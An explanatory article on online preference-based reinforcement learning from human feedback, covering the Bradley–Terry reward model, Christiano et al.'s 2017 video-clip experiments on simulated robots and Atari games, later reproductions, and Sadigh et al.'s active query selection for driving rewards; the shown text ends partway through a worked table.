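# Online Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

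## What the methods do, and the terms needed to follow them

Online preference-based reinforcement learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training an agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, when nobody has written down a formula for good performance. During training, a person repeatedly picks the better of two short behaviours. A program fits a scoring function to these choices, and the agent uses learning or planning to find behaviour that scores well.

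Two 2017 papers gave the approach its present form. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained neural networks on people's judgments of video clips. Sadigh and colleagues used hand-built descriptions of behaviour and had a program compute the questions to ask people. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT later adopted a version of the idea for text.

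### A task that is easier to judge than to describe

Suppose someone wants a backflip from Hopper, a robot with a single jointed leg that exists only in a simulator, a program that computes how bodies move when forces act on them. Nearly anyone can watch Hopper and tell whether it has flipped. Demonstrating the flip is much harder, because the demonstrator would have to choose the force at every joint, many times a second, for a body quite unlike a human one. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares this to sports coaching, where a coach typically cannot perform at the athlete's level but can still give helpful feedback.

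A backflip is also awkward to describe in a formula. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes a formula for one that took two hours to write. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a weighted sum, in which height has a weight of 0.3, a term for the work of the motors 0.1, and backward sliding 0.05. Such weights can probably be found only by trial and error. The formula produced a backflip, but the researchers thought it less elegant than the one Hopper learned from about 900 human judgments, which took less than an hour of a person's time. This comparison covers a single behaviour, and the researchers both supplied the judgments and assessed the result, so it illustrates the problem but does not measure it well.

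Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation (for Hopper, its height, joint angles and speeds) and outputs an action (the forces at its joints). The **policy** is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the action from the observation. In the ordinary setting the environment also supplies a **reward**, a number for how good that step was. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total

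$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. OpenAI's backflip formula is a reward function in this sense. A **rollout** is a run of the policy in the simulator, recorded as observations and actions. A **segment** is a short stretch of a rollout, typically one to two seconds, which a person sees as a video clip.

Preference-based methods replace the written reward with a person's judgments. One question (which of these two segments is better?) and its answer make up a **comparison**, which counts as one label. The **reward model** is a function fitted to the comparisons. It scores every step, and the agent trains on those scores as it would on a written reward. The person can't score each step because there are too many. Hopper went through about 70 hours of simulated experience while learning to flip, but 900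 pairs of two-second clips add up to no more than an hour of footage, so the reward model has to score the steps the person never sees.

To test these methods, researchers often use benchmark tasks that have a built-in reward. They hide this **true reward** from the agent and use it only to score the finished policy or to run a **simulated teacher**. A simulated teacher is a program that answers the comparisons in place of a person, with or without deliberate errors.

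### From answers to rewards

Fitting a reward to answers requires an assumption about how rewards produce answers. The usual one is the **Bradley–Terry model**, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write R(A) for the sum of the rewards that the reward model gives to the steps of segment A, and R(B) likewise for segment B. The probability that the person prefers A is then

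$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two sums. If Hopper's clip A has a summed reward of 1.2 and clip B has 0.2, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a predicted probability of 0.73 that a person would choose A. Equal sums give 0.5. Christiano and colleagues note that Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

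Fitting means adjusting the reward model until its predictions agree with the recorded answers as well as possible. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, which adds up the following quantity over all comparisons:

$$-\big[\mu_A \ln P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \ln P(B \succ A)\big]$$

Here μ represents the person's answer. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reproduces the screen, which has four buttons: left is better, right is better, a tie, and "can't tell". Choosing A sets μ<sub>A</sub> to 1 and μ<sub>B</sub> to 0, a tie sets both to one half, and the program discards pairs the person could not compare.

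In the worked case, an answer of A gives a loss of −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. An answer of B gives a loss of about 1.31, because the model had given it a probability of only 0.27. Training adjusts the rewards in proportion to the error in the predicted probability, so the surprising answer changes them almost three times as much as the expected one. Since the answer covers the whole clip, a single comparison constrains only the two sums of rewards, and the program cannot determine from it which moment of the flip led to the preference. It has to estimate the value of individual steps from many comparisons in which similar steps appear alongside different ones.

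The answers also do not determine two features of the reward. One is its zero point. Adding 5 to the reward of every step, with ten steps in each clip, raises the sums to 51.2 and 50.2. The difference is still 1, so the prediction is still 0.73. The prediction stays the same only because the clips have equal length. If clip B had twelve steps, its sum would rise by 60 while clip A's rose by 50, and the predicted probability that the person prefers A would fall from 0.73 to almost 0.

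Adding a constant to the learned reward at every step can change the agent's behavior even when it doesn't affect the comparisons. If an episode (one run of the task from start to finish) ends when the robot falls over, a large positive constant encourages the robot to stay up, and a large negative one encourages it to fall quickly. Christiano and colleagues didn't let episodes end early, mainly because an early ending reveals information about the task. They also shifted and rescaled the learned rewards to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread before training the agent on them.

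The reward's scale is also open, because it depends on how much noise the model assumes in the answers. Doubling every reward in the example raises the difference to 2 and the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.88. If the formula divided the difference by a noise parameter, doubling that parameter too would bring the prediction back to 0.73, and no set of answers could distinguish the two versions. The Bradley–Terry formula above fixes the parameter at 1, so one unit of reward is by definition the gap at which a person picks the better clip 73% of the time. A large gap in learned reward may therefore mean that the person cares a great deal about the difference, or only that the difference is easy to see. With a simulated teacher that never errs, the scale has no natural limit, because once a reward function reproduces every answer, scaling it up lowers the loss further. Something else,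 such as a penalty on large network weights, has to limit the scale.

*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) fixes the size of the function that scores behaviour and treats the noise in a person's comparisons as unknown. It assumes that the person never errs when two behaviours differ in value by more than some threshold. Below that threshold, errors become steadily more likely as the difference shrinks, reaching a probability of one half when the values are equal.

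### Three meanings of "online"

Researchers use the word "online" for three properties that often come together but need not:

- Comparisons arrive during training, so the reward model changes while the agent is learning from it.
- The policy gathers fresh experience by acting in its environment or simulator.
- The questions concern current behaviour, meaning what the agent does now and not what it or some other agent did earlier.

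**Online collection** means gathering comparisons during training, on behaviour that the current learner produces or selects. The word "selects" matters for methods like that of Sadigh and colleagues, in which the program computes the behaviours to ask about from what it has learned so far, and no policy in training need have produced them. **Offline collection** means fixing the behaviours, and usually the comparisons as well, before the policy is trained. Several combinations occur:

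| Arrangement | Comparisons arrive during training | Policy gathers fresh experience | Questions concern current behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full online loop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All questions at the start, then ordinary training | No | Yes | No |
| Questions one after another about a fixed archive of recordings | Yes | No | No |
| Archive and answers both fixed in advance | No | No | No |

Christiano and colleagues tested a variant of the kind in the second row, which they called "no online queries". Its agent kept exploring the simulator throughout training, and only the comparisons were fixed. The variant's poor results are therefore evidence about stale comparisons, and we can conclude little from them about an agent that must learn everything from recordings.

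**On-policy** algorithms learn only from fresh rollouts of the current policy, which they then discard. **Off-policy** algorithms also reuse older rollouts, stored in a **replay buffer**. A method with a replay buffer can still be online, because the agent usually keeps adding new experience to the buffer. However, a question drawn from the buffer may concern behaviour that the agent no longer produces.

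### Methods before 2017

Learning from human judgments predates 2017. In TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, a person scores single actions instead of comparing clips. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019), the trainer watches the agent and marks an action as bad, neutral or good (−1, 0 or +1). A program learns to predict the mark, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted mark. Because the agent does not add up marks over time, the trainer's mark has to account for where the action will lead, which is hard to judge for one joint movement early in a backflip.

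Comparisons of whole behaviours came from a French group motivated by swarm robotics, where the designer knows what the swarm should do but not what each robot should do. In Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), a robot performs a complete trajectory, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and a program refits its estimate of what the expert values and searches for a better policy. In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal after an average of 39 demonstrations, compared with 140 when the search used the expert's rankings directly instead of a learned estimate. The same group's follow-up, *APRIL* (2012), added **query selection**, a rule for choosing which behaviour to show the expert next. On two small problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient, it needed about 15 rankings to catch up with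 a method that started from an expert's demonstration. Each problem has only two state variables, and in both papers a program stood in for the expert, so the small counts are weak evidence of how many rankings a real person would have to give.

The score in *APRIL* was linear in features that Akrour and colleagues obtained automatically, by clustering similar sensor and motor readings and recording the fraction of its time the robot spent in each cluster. Christiano and colleagues are therefore only half right about *APRIL* when they describe the group's 2012 and 2014 work as assuming a reward linear in hand-coded features. The expert also had to watch whole trajectories, which was probably a heavier restriction than the linear score. Trajectories ran up to 1,000 time steps in the car problem, and the group's 2014 paper concedes that long demonstrations make ranking errors more likely.

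Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) introduced short clips in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. Their clips lasted ten time steps in most tasks, and a few seconds of riding in a bicycle simulator. Both clips in a pair began from the same state, which makes the comparison fair but requires a simulator that can restart from any chosen point. They inferred a policy directly from the expert's answers, using hand-made features of the state, instead of learning a reward. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever clip is closer to what that policy would have done. Their expert was also a program that answered according to the same model the learner assumed, and a real person's answers would not fit that model as well.

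Christiano and colleagues mostly changed the scale, which required dropping several assumptions. They replaced linear scores with neural networks, so the reward model could work from the screen images of Atari games, and their simulated robots had dozens of degrees of freedom. Clips no longer had to start from the same state. The people comparing them were largely contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, but less than ten times as much human time, because a short clip takes only seconds to judge. Sadigh and colleagues kept the hand-built features and focused on choosing the questions, reasoning that one well-chosen comparison can be as informative as many random ones.

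## Training an agent from video clips: Christiano et al. (2017)

Christiano and colleagues train two neural networks at once, a policy and a reward model, while a person answers questions about the policy's latest behaviour. The networks depend on each other because the reward model learns only about behaviour the policy has produced, and the policy can improve only as far as the reward model ranks better behaviour above worse. Most details of the procedure deal with this dependence or with the small number of answers the person gives.

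### Three processes and what passes between them

Three programs run side by side:

- Policy training runs the policy in the simulator, scores every step with the reward model, and adjusts the policy to raise the total score.
- Comparison cuts segments out of the latest rollouts, pairs them up and shows the pairs to a person.
- Reward fitting keeps refitting the reward model as answers come in.

Policy training produces rollouts, people compare clips from them, and reward fitting uses their answers to update the reward model, which goes back to policy training. These three processes run asynchronously, so none waits for the others to finish. This suits the task because the simulator produces experience much faster than anyone can watch it.

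Matthew Rahtz's *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) describes his eight-month side project to rebuild the method. His published code shows one way to connect the programs. Because clips are easy to produce, policy training sends a new clip only when the queue to the comparison program is empty, and otherwise discards it. The comparison program keeps each answer until it can pass it on, since answers take human effort. Policy training and reward fitting each keep a copy of the reward model, and the software copies new weights from one to the other.

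The programs have to wait at the start, when there is no reward model worth training on. OpenAI's *Gathering Human Feedback* announced *rl-teacher*, an open-source version of the system, and the code's instructions describe this opening phase. A policy that acts at random collects 875 segments. The program then waits until a person has compared 175 pairs and fits the reward model to those answers. After that, the policy begins to learn, and the program requests a new comparison every few seconds.

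In principle, any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy. Christiano and colleagues preferred policy-gradient methods, which shift the policy directly towards actions that scored better than expected, because earlier researchers had used them successfully with rewards that change during training. For the robots they used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy. For Atari games they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), with 16 copies of the game running in parallel. They kept settings that had worked for ordinary rewards and adjusted only TRPO's entropy bonus, a small extra reward for varied actions. If the bonus is too small, the agent may stop exploring while the reward model is still changing.

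| Setting | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Segment length | 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps) | 1.7 seconds (25 steps) |
| Policy training | TRPO, discount factor 0.995 | A2C, discount factor 0.99 |
| Reward model | Two layers of 64 units | Four convolutional layers, then a layer of 64 units |
| Input to the reward model | Observation and action | The last four screen images |
| Standard deviation of the learned reward | 1 | 0.05 |
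| Comparisons before the policy starts to learn | 25% of the total | 500 |
| Comparisons used for fitting | All | The latest 3,000 |

The comparison program draws ten times as many pairs of clips as the person will see and keeps those on which several reward models disagree most. In some tasks, this worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

### Fitting the reward model to a few thousand answers

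A neural network can memorise a few thousand labelled comparisons without learning anything that carries over to new behaviour. The risk is considerable here because the network trains on the same comparisons so many times. In the Atari experiments, it typically processed one comparison for every ten steps the agent took. Over a run of 50 million steps, that is about 5 million in total, so each of 5,500 comparisons would be used about 900 times on average.

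Christiano and colleagues therefore fit an **ensemble** of three reward models. For each model, the program randomly draws as many comparisons as the database contains, with replacement, so some comparisons appear several times and others never. The three models end up agreeing except where the answers leave it unclear which behaviour is better. The agent trains on the average of the three models' rewards. Because the answers do not fix the zero point or scale of a learned reward, the program normalises each model's output separately before averaging. Otherwise, a model whose rewards happened to be ten times larger than the others' would dominate the average.

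Each model also has a validation set, a share of the comparisons that it never trains on. The share is 1/e, or about 37%, which is also what this kind of resampling leaves out on average. The program adjusts a penalty on large network weights to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio suggests that the model is memorising answers and needs a stronger penalty, and a lower one suggests that the penalty is keeping it from learning from them. In some domains, including Atari, the researchers also used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of the network during training.

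A further change concerns human error. In the plain Bradley–Terry model, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap in reward grows. Real people sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that a person answers at random 10% of the time, and half of those random answers will favour A:

$$P'(A \succ B) = 0.9 \, P(A \succ B) + 0.05$$

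In the earlier example, where clip A led by one unit of reward, the adjustment lowers the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.71. It matters much more when the gap is large, because it keeps the prediction between 0.05 and 0.95. Suppose the gap is 6 and the person picks the worse clip. Under the plain formula, the gradient of the loss with respect to the difference between the two sums has a magnitude of 0.998, close to the maximum of 1. Under the adjusted formula it is about 0.04, so a single mistaken answer has almost no effect. However, a correct answer has equally little effect when the reward model is confident and wrong. Rahtz initially left the adjustment out of his version because he could not see how it would affect the gradients, but this example shows that it shrinks them when an answer contradicts a confident prediction.

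Training on a tie pulls the two clips' summed rewards together. A simulated teacher also produces ties, because points are rare in many Atari games and the teacher rates two clips as equal when neither contains any. Christiano and colleagues found that such ties never made up a large majority of the answers and were still informative as long as they were not too common.

For Atari, the reward model trains on only the latest 3,000 comparisons. Without this limit, new comparisons would make up a shrinking share of the data just as the agent was reaching unfamiliar parts of the game. By the end of a run with 5,500 comparisons, training no longer uses the oldest 2,500, including all 500 about the untrained policy. The reward model can then lose what it learned from them, which could be a problem if the agent returned to its early mistakes.

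### Removing hints about the task

An agent that never sees the reward can still learn a good deal about a task from its environment. For example, it can learn from an episode ending early when the robot falls over. Christiano and colleagues replaced these endings with a penalty in the true reward, which the agent had to discover through the comparisons. In Atari games, they hid lost lives and game endings so that the agent experienced one continuous game. In every game except Pong, the simulated teacher counted a penalty in place of the ending when it judged a clip.

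Atari games also show the score on the screen, so a network that takes the screen as input could simply learn to read the score. The researchers covered the score with a black rectangle in all seven games. They also hid the count of remaining enemy ships in BeamRider, a shooting game, and the speedometer in Enduro, a racing game.

They also removed the robot tasks' standard penalty for large forces at the joints, because a person can't see those forces in a video. This makes the true reward different from the standard benchmark's, so the scores are not directly comparable with those other researchers report for the same robots.

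### Spreading 700 comparisons over a training run

The reward model needs many answers early, since the policy learns nothing useful from a poor one. It also needs some answers late, when the agent behaves in ways that no earlier clip showed. Christiano and colleagues balance these needs with a rate of questioning that falls over time. On the simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons come from the untrained policy. With 700 in total, this makes 175 before training and 525 during it. After T frames of training, the rate of questioning is proportional to

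$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000}$$

The rate has dropped to half its starting value at 2 million frames, to a quarter at 6 million and to an eighth at 14 million. The number of questions between frame a and frame b is the area under this curve, which is proportional to

$$\ln \frac{b + 2{,}000{,}000}{a + 2{,}000{,}000}$$

This gives ln(4/2) for frames 0 to 2 million and ln(8/4) for frames 2 to 6 million. Both equal ln 2, so the two periods receive the same number of labels although the second is twice as long. Frames 6 to 14 million also receive that number. In a run of 14 million frames, each of these three periods would get 175 of the remaining 525 comparisons, as many as the untrained policy got.

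In the Atari runs, the labeling rate follows a similar curve, with 5 million in place of 2 million, but the program lowers it in steps, every 5 million frames. The program also trains the reward model for 200 passes over the first 500 comparisons before the policy starts to learn. This reduces the risk that the agent irreversibly learns a bad policy while the reward model is still close to random.

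Contractors worked at uneven rates, and one strayed so far from the schedule that progress on Hopper became visibly irregular. The exact shape of the schedule may not matter much, though. The released *rl-teacher* code uses an exponential decay instead, and Rahtz trained agents on two Atari games while asking questions at a constant rate.

### Results on eight simulated robots

The eight robot tasks range from Pendulum, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, to Ant, which uses a four-legged robot. The others are Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah, Reacher and Double-pendulum. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on each task with 700 human comparisons, with 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons from a simulated teacher that never errs, and with the true reward. They scored every agent by the true reward. Results are averaged over five runs, except those from human comparisons, which come from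 one run per task. Contractors made the human comparisons for six tasks, and one of the researchers made them for Reacher and Cheetah because time was short.

With 700 labels, the agents performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward on all eight tasks, although their training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This is surprising at first, because the simulated labels are derived entirely from the true reward and contain only part of its information.

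The researchers suggest that the learned reward may be better shaped. Reward shaping gives credit for steps towards a goal as well as for reaching it, which makes trial and error easier. A reward model fitted to clips tends to do this because it gives positive rewards to whatever usually comes just before success. In Pong, Rahtz noticed that his reward model seemed to give a small positive reward whenever the agent hit the ball, although the simulated teacher's preferences depended only on points. In the conference version of their paper, however, Christiano and colleagues add that the relative scale of the rewards or the entropy bonus could also explain the difference. They didn't run an experiment to separate these explanations.

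Human answers were usually slightly less useful than simulated ones. Depending on the task, a human comparison ranged from half as useful as a simulated one to equally useful. The exception was the Ant task, where human answers did significantly better.

### Results on seven Atari games

The Atari experiments used 5,500 human comparisons per game, again in a single run. Results for the other conditions are averages of three runs. Christiano and colleagues say they used 350, 700 and 1,400 simulated labels, the same numbers as for the robots. This is probably a mistake, since the procedure uses 500 comparisons before training begins, and they later report results with 3,300 labels.

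The simulated teacher's answers worked well in some games and poorly in others. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 answers were enough for the agent to match or nearly match one trained on the game's own score. In Seaquest and Qbert, the agent learned more slowly but eventually came close to the score-trained agent. In Space Invaders and Breakout, it never matched the score-trained agent but still improved a lot. It often cleared the first level of Space Invaders, and it scored 20 in Breakout, or 50 with enough answers. Enduro was hard to learn from either the simulated answers or the score itself.

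In most games, agents trained on human answers performed similarly to or slightly worse than agents trained on the same number of simulated labels. Their results often resembled those from 40% fewer simulated labels, meaning 5,500 human answers were about as useful as 3,300 perfect ones. Christiano and colleagues offer three possible reasons, though they didn't measure how much each contributed: people make mistakes, different contractors judged the same run by different standards, and contractors worked in bursts, so many of their answers concerned a narrow range of situations.

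In their DeepMind post, Leike and colleagues write that the system did not work at all in a couple of games, such as Qbert and Breakout. But the paper reports such a failure only for Qbert with human answers, where the agent never learned to get past the first level.

### Why people did worse on Qbert

In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of blocks, changing their colour by landing on them and avoiding enemies and the edge. With the simulated teacher's answers, the agent came close to the level of ordinary training, so the game can be learned from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues suspect that people found the short clips confusing. In 1.7 seconds, it can be hard to see whether a hop changed a block or landed on one already changed.

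*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up, supports this in part. It compared learned rewards with the game's score over stretches of different length. Over 25 steps, the length of a clip, the reward learned from people did not distinguish between covering one tile and two, but the reward learned from simulated answers did. Over 1,000 steps, both rewards followed the score well. People therefore missed fine differences but still conveyed the overall goal.

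In the follow-up, the agent learned despite those coarser judgments, and human answers gave results similar to simulated ones on Qbert. But the agents there started by imitating recordings of a person playing. With such recordings, 1,100 simulated labels produced a better Qbert player than 6,800 did without them. Human answers that are too coarse to teach the game from scratch may well be enough for an agent that can already play a little. The original failure may also have been chance, since it comes from a single run.

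### Why people did better on Ant and Enduro

Christiano and colleagues gave the contractors a written description of each task, which put the benchmark's reward into words, so the contractors were not judging by their own taste. In Hopper, the robot's centre should move to the right, and height is the tiebreaker if two clips are about equal on this. In Reacher, where a robot arm has to touch a target, staying at a middling distance throughout a clip is better than being near for part of it and far away for the rest. Atari contractors also had to play the game for five minutes before judging clips. The experiments therefore measure how well people can convey a goal that someone has already written down, which is easier than conveying one that nobody can put into words.

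On Ant, the contractors' feedback worked better than the simulated teacher's largely because the task description gave them a better rule. They were told to prefer the clip in which the robot stands upright, and to consider speed only when both robots or neither were standing. An upright robot is in a good position to learn to walk. The benchmark's reward also included a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. A program that followed the contractors' rule might have done just as well as they did.

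In Enduro, the player has to overtake other cars, and an agent that acts at random hardly ever does. If neither clip shows the player overtaking a car, the simulated teacher's answer gives little information. A person can see when the player is gaining on the car ahead, and the contractors tended to reward any such progress. The agent trained on their answers achieved results that Leike and colleagues describe as superhuman, and it did better than an agent trained on the game's score with the same family of algorithms.

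However, the comparison depends on the algorithm. Christiano and colleagues note that the agent did about as well as DQN, another well-known algorithm, trained on the score. Ibarz and colleagues used a descendant of DQN and found no advantage for human answers over simulated ones on Enduro. Human answers were better in only one of nine games, Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game.

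Ibarz and colleagues attribute much of this to the same habit that had helped on Enduro. Their annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The reward model learned to reward those moments, and the agent got stuck repeating them. In Montezuma's Revenge, people also penalised the character's death, which the game's score does not. Rewarding progress apparently helps when the progress leads to the goal, as closing in on a car leads to passing it, and does harm when the agent can collect the reward repeatedly without getting further.

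### How far to trust the comparison with a simulated teacher

Each human result is less reliable because it comes from a single run. Rahtz once repeated a configuration that had trained an agent on a very simple task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, and only one of three new runs succeeded. If outcomes vary that much on an easy task, a small difference between one human run and an average of three or five simulated runs could easily be due to luck. The broad finding, that ordinary people can train these agents with somewhat more answers than a perfect teacher would need, is more reliable than the result for any one task because it draws on fifteen tasks.

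*B-Pref* (2021), a later benchmark for preference-based methods, also describes perfect simulated answers as unrealistic and replaces them with teachers that are irrational in various ways. Recent direct comparisons between simulated teachers and people exist mainly for offline collection. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average scores of 78.6 for a scripted teacher and 75.5 for people across seven datasets of recorded robot behaviour. The whole drop comes from two datasets of a walking robot, and on one of them the score falls from 108.1 to 90.8. Two of the scripted scores are identical, including their error margins, which may be a copying error, so the averages are approximate. The results fit the earlier pattern of a modest average gap and a large gap on particular tasks, but they do not test the online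 loop because the agent learns from recordings.

The instructions given to the contractors may also have affected the gap. Contractors were told to judge only the events in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, which matches the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that people add up the rewards within a segment. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants were trained to judge this way and others to judge by regret, roughly how far the agent's choices fell short of the best ones available, before each compared 50 pairs. Answers from people trained on regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those of an untrained group, provided that the reward function was also fitted on the assumption that people judge by regret. Training people to add up rewards gave comparatively poor results when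 the reward function was fitted on that assumption. Christiano and colleagues report no test of other instructions, so the effect of theirs is unknown.

### Behaviours without a benchmark reward

Nobody needs human feedback for a task that already has a reward function. Christiano and colleagues therefore also trained three behaviours that had none, with the same settings as before:

- Hopper's backflip took 900 comparisons. The robot lands upright each time and flips again.
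- Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, in less than an hour of human time.
- The car in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, from about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play. It kept almost exactly even for a substantial part of each episode, but changes in the background confused it.

The researchers answered the questions for all three behaviours themselves. They knew how the algorithm worked and exactly what they wanted to see, so we can't tell from their numbers how many comparisons a contractor would need. The evidence of success is a set of videos. The makers of *rl-teacher* later added a walking robot that does ballet and a tap-dancing Cheetah, and they say they picked the best videos.

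Rahtz independently reproduced the Enduro behaviour using his own answers. He set a time limit on the game so that the weather and background never changed. He spent about an hour on 500 comparisons of clips from a random policy, half an hour fitting the reward model, and another hour training the policy while he continued to answer. He used a single reward model instead of an ensemble, chose pairs at random, and used dropout without the adjustable weight penalty. The refinements he left out are evidently not essential for a simple goal in a simplified game, but they may still be useful elsewhere.

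Other parts of the system were more sensitive to implementation details. Rahtz lost a couple of months because he forgot to normalise the reward model's input images. Later he fixed a mistake in his dropout code, which had been switching off different units for the two clips in a pair, and the fix broke training completely. In both cases, the reward model's accuracy at predicting answers looked normal. He also noted that his comparisons covered nearly every position a car could take on the track, so the reward model may have succeeded by memorising examples.

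## Learning a reward by computed questions: Sadigh et al. (2017)

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had a program compute both behaviours in every question from scratch, choosing them so that the answer would reveal as much as possible about what the person wants. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, could ask only about behaviour that their policy had already produced. Sadigh and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car that shares a road with another vehicle. Sadigh's dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the method and experiments in a chapter with the same title as the paper.

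Most people can demonstrate driving, but a demonstration shows how they drive, which may not be how they want to be driven. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) cites an earlier study in which people thought they wanted a car that drove like them but preferred a more defensive one. Comparisons avoid this problem. They can also cover situations that rarely appear in ordinary driving data, such as a choice between two bad outcomes.

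### A reward with five unknown numbers

A trajectory here means the states and actions of both cars over a short fixed period, which is five time steps in the experiments. The designer first writes a list of features, which are formulas that each measure one aspect of a trajectory. Sadigh uses five: how close the car comes to the edges of the road, how well it keeps to its lane, how far its speed is from the limit, how well it points along the road, and how close it gets to the other car. The reward of a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum of the features:

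$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi) = w_1\Phi_1(\xi) + \dots + w_5\Phi_5(\xi)$$

Φ(ξ) is the feature values summed over the time steps, and w is the weights. Only the five weights are unknown, so the program has far fewer numbers to learn than the neural networks of Christiano and colleagues, which had thousands.

The program keeps a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single estimate. At the start, every weight vector with a length of at most 1 is equally likely. After each answer, the program multiplies the probability of each weight vector by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer. Let d be the features of the trajectory the person chose minus the features of the one they rejected. The multiplying factor is then

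$$f_d(w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot d}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, because w·d is the difference between the two rewards. Each answer multiplies a weight vector's probability by 0.88 if the vector gives the chosen trajectory a reward 2 higher than the other, and by 0.12 if it gives a reward 2 lower. No answer rules out a weight vector, so later answers can correct a mistake. Researchers still use this answer model. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) notes that it has also recovered rewards from comparisons made by vision-language models, which take both images and text as input.

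Sadigh et al. (2017) limit the length of the weight vector w to at most 1 because scaling all the weights does not change which trajectory has the higher reward. The scale of a Bradley–Terry reward also reflects how noisy the answers are, so the limit caps how reliable the program can assume a person's answers are.

### Sampling from the distribution

After a few answers the distribution has no simple formula, so the program represents it by samples drawn with a Metropolis algorithm, a random walk through the space of weights. The walk always accepts a step to a more probable weight vector and accepts a step to a less probable one only sometimes, depending on the ratio of the two probabilities. Because only ratios matter, the program never has to rescale the distribution so that it adds up to 1. The distribution is log-concave, so it has no separate peaks where the walk could get stuck.

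The walk is most efficient if it starts at the peak, but finding the peak of many logistic factors multiplied together takes an optimisation of its own. Sadigh avoids this step by replacing the logistic factor with a similar one:

$$\min(1,\ e^{w \cdot d})$$

At w = 0 this factor equals 1, its highest possible value, whatever the person answered. The walk can therefore always start from zero. The factor leaves the probability of a weight vector unchanged if it agrees with the answer and reduces it exponentially if it disagrees. (The algorithm as printed in the dissertation has the sign of the answer outside the exponential, which would produce negative probabilities. The formula in the text has it inside, so the listing is presumably a misprint.)

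### How the program computes a question

In each question, the person compares two trajectories for the car in the same scenario. The scenario fixes where both vehicles start and everything the other vehicle will do. The program chooses both the scenario and the two trajectories.

It makes this choice by looking at volume, meaning the total of the distribution before any rescaling. Every answer multiplies the distribution by a factor of at most 1, so every answer removes some volume. The program does not know which answer the person will give. It therefore works out how much volume each answer would remove and looks for the question where the smaller of these two amounts is as large as possible:

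$$\max_{x_0,\,u_R,\,u_A,\,u_B}\ \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}_w[1 - f_{\delta}(w)],\ \ \mathbb{E}_w[1 - f_{-\delta}(w)]\,\big\}, \qquad \delta = \Phi(\xi_A) - \Phi(\xi_B)$$

Here x₀ is the starting state, u<sub>R</sub> the other vehicle's actions, and u<sub>A</sub> and u<sub>B</sub> the car's actions in the two trajectories. 𝔼<sub>w</sub> is the average over the current distribution of weights, which the program estimates by averaging over its samples.

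The search is continuous, so the program can calculate gradients that show how a small change in one action would alter the rest of the trajectory, its features, and the volume removed. According to Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, a quasi-Newton method, a standard algorithm that uses such gradients, can solve the problem. Both trajectories must obey the vehicle's dynamics, the equations that give each state from the previous state and the actions, so the program cannot ask about a car that jumps sideways, even if the answer would be informative.

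A small example shows how questions differ. Suppose there are only two features, speed and distance from the other car, and four equally likely weight vectors. A person with weights (1, 0) wants only to go fast, one with (−1, 0) only to go slowly, one with (0, 1) only to keep far from the other car, and one with (0, −1) only to stay close to it. In one question, trajectory A is 2 units faster than B and keeps the same distance. In the other, A is 2 units faster and keeps 2 units more distance. The person answers A both times.

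| Weights | Shortcut factor, d = (2, 0) | Shortcut factor, d = (2, 2) | Logistic factor, d = (2, 0) | Logistic factor, d = (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
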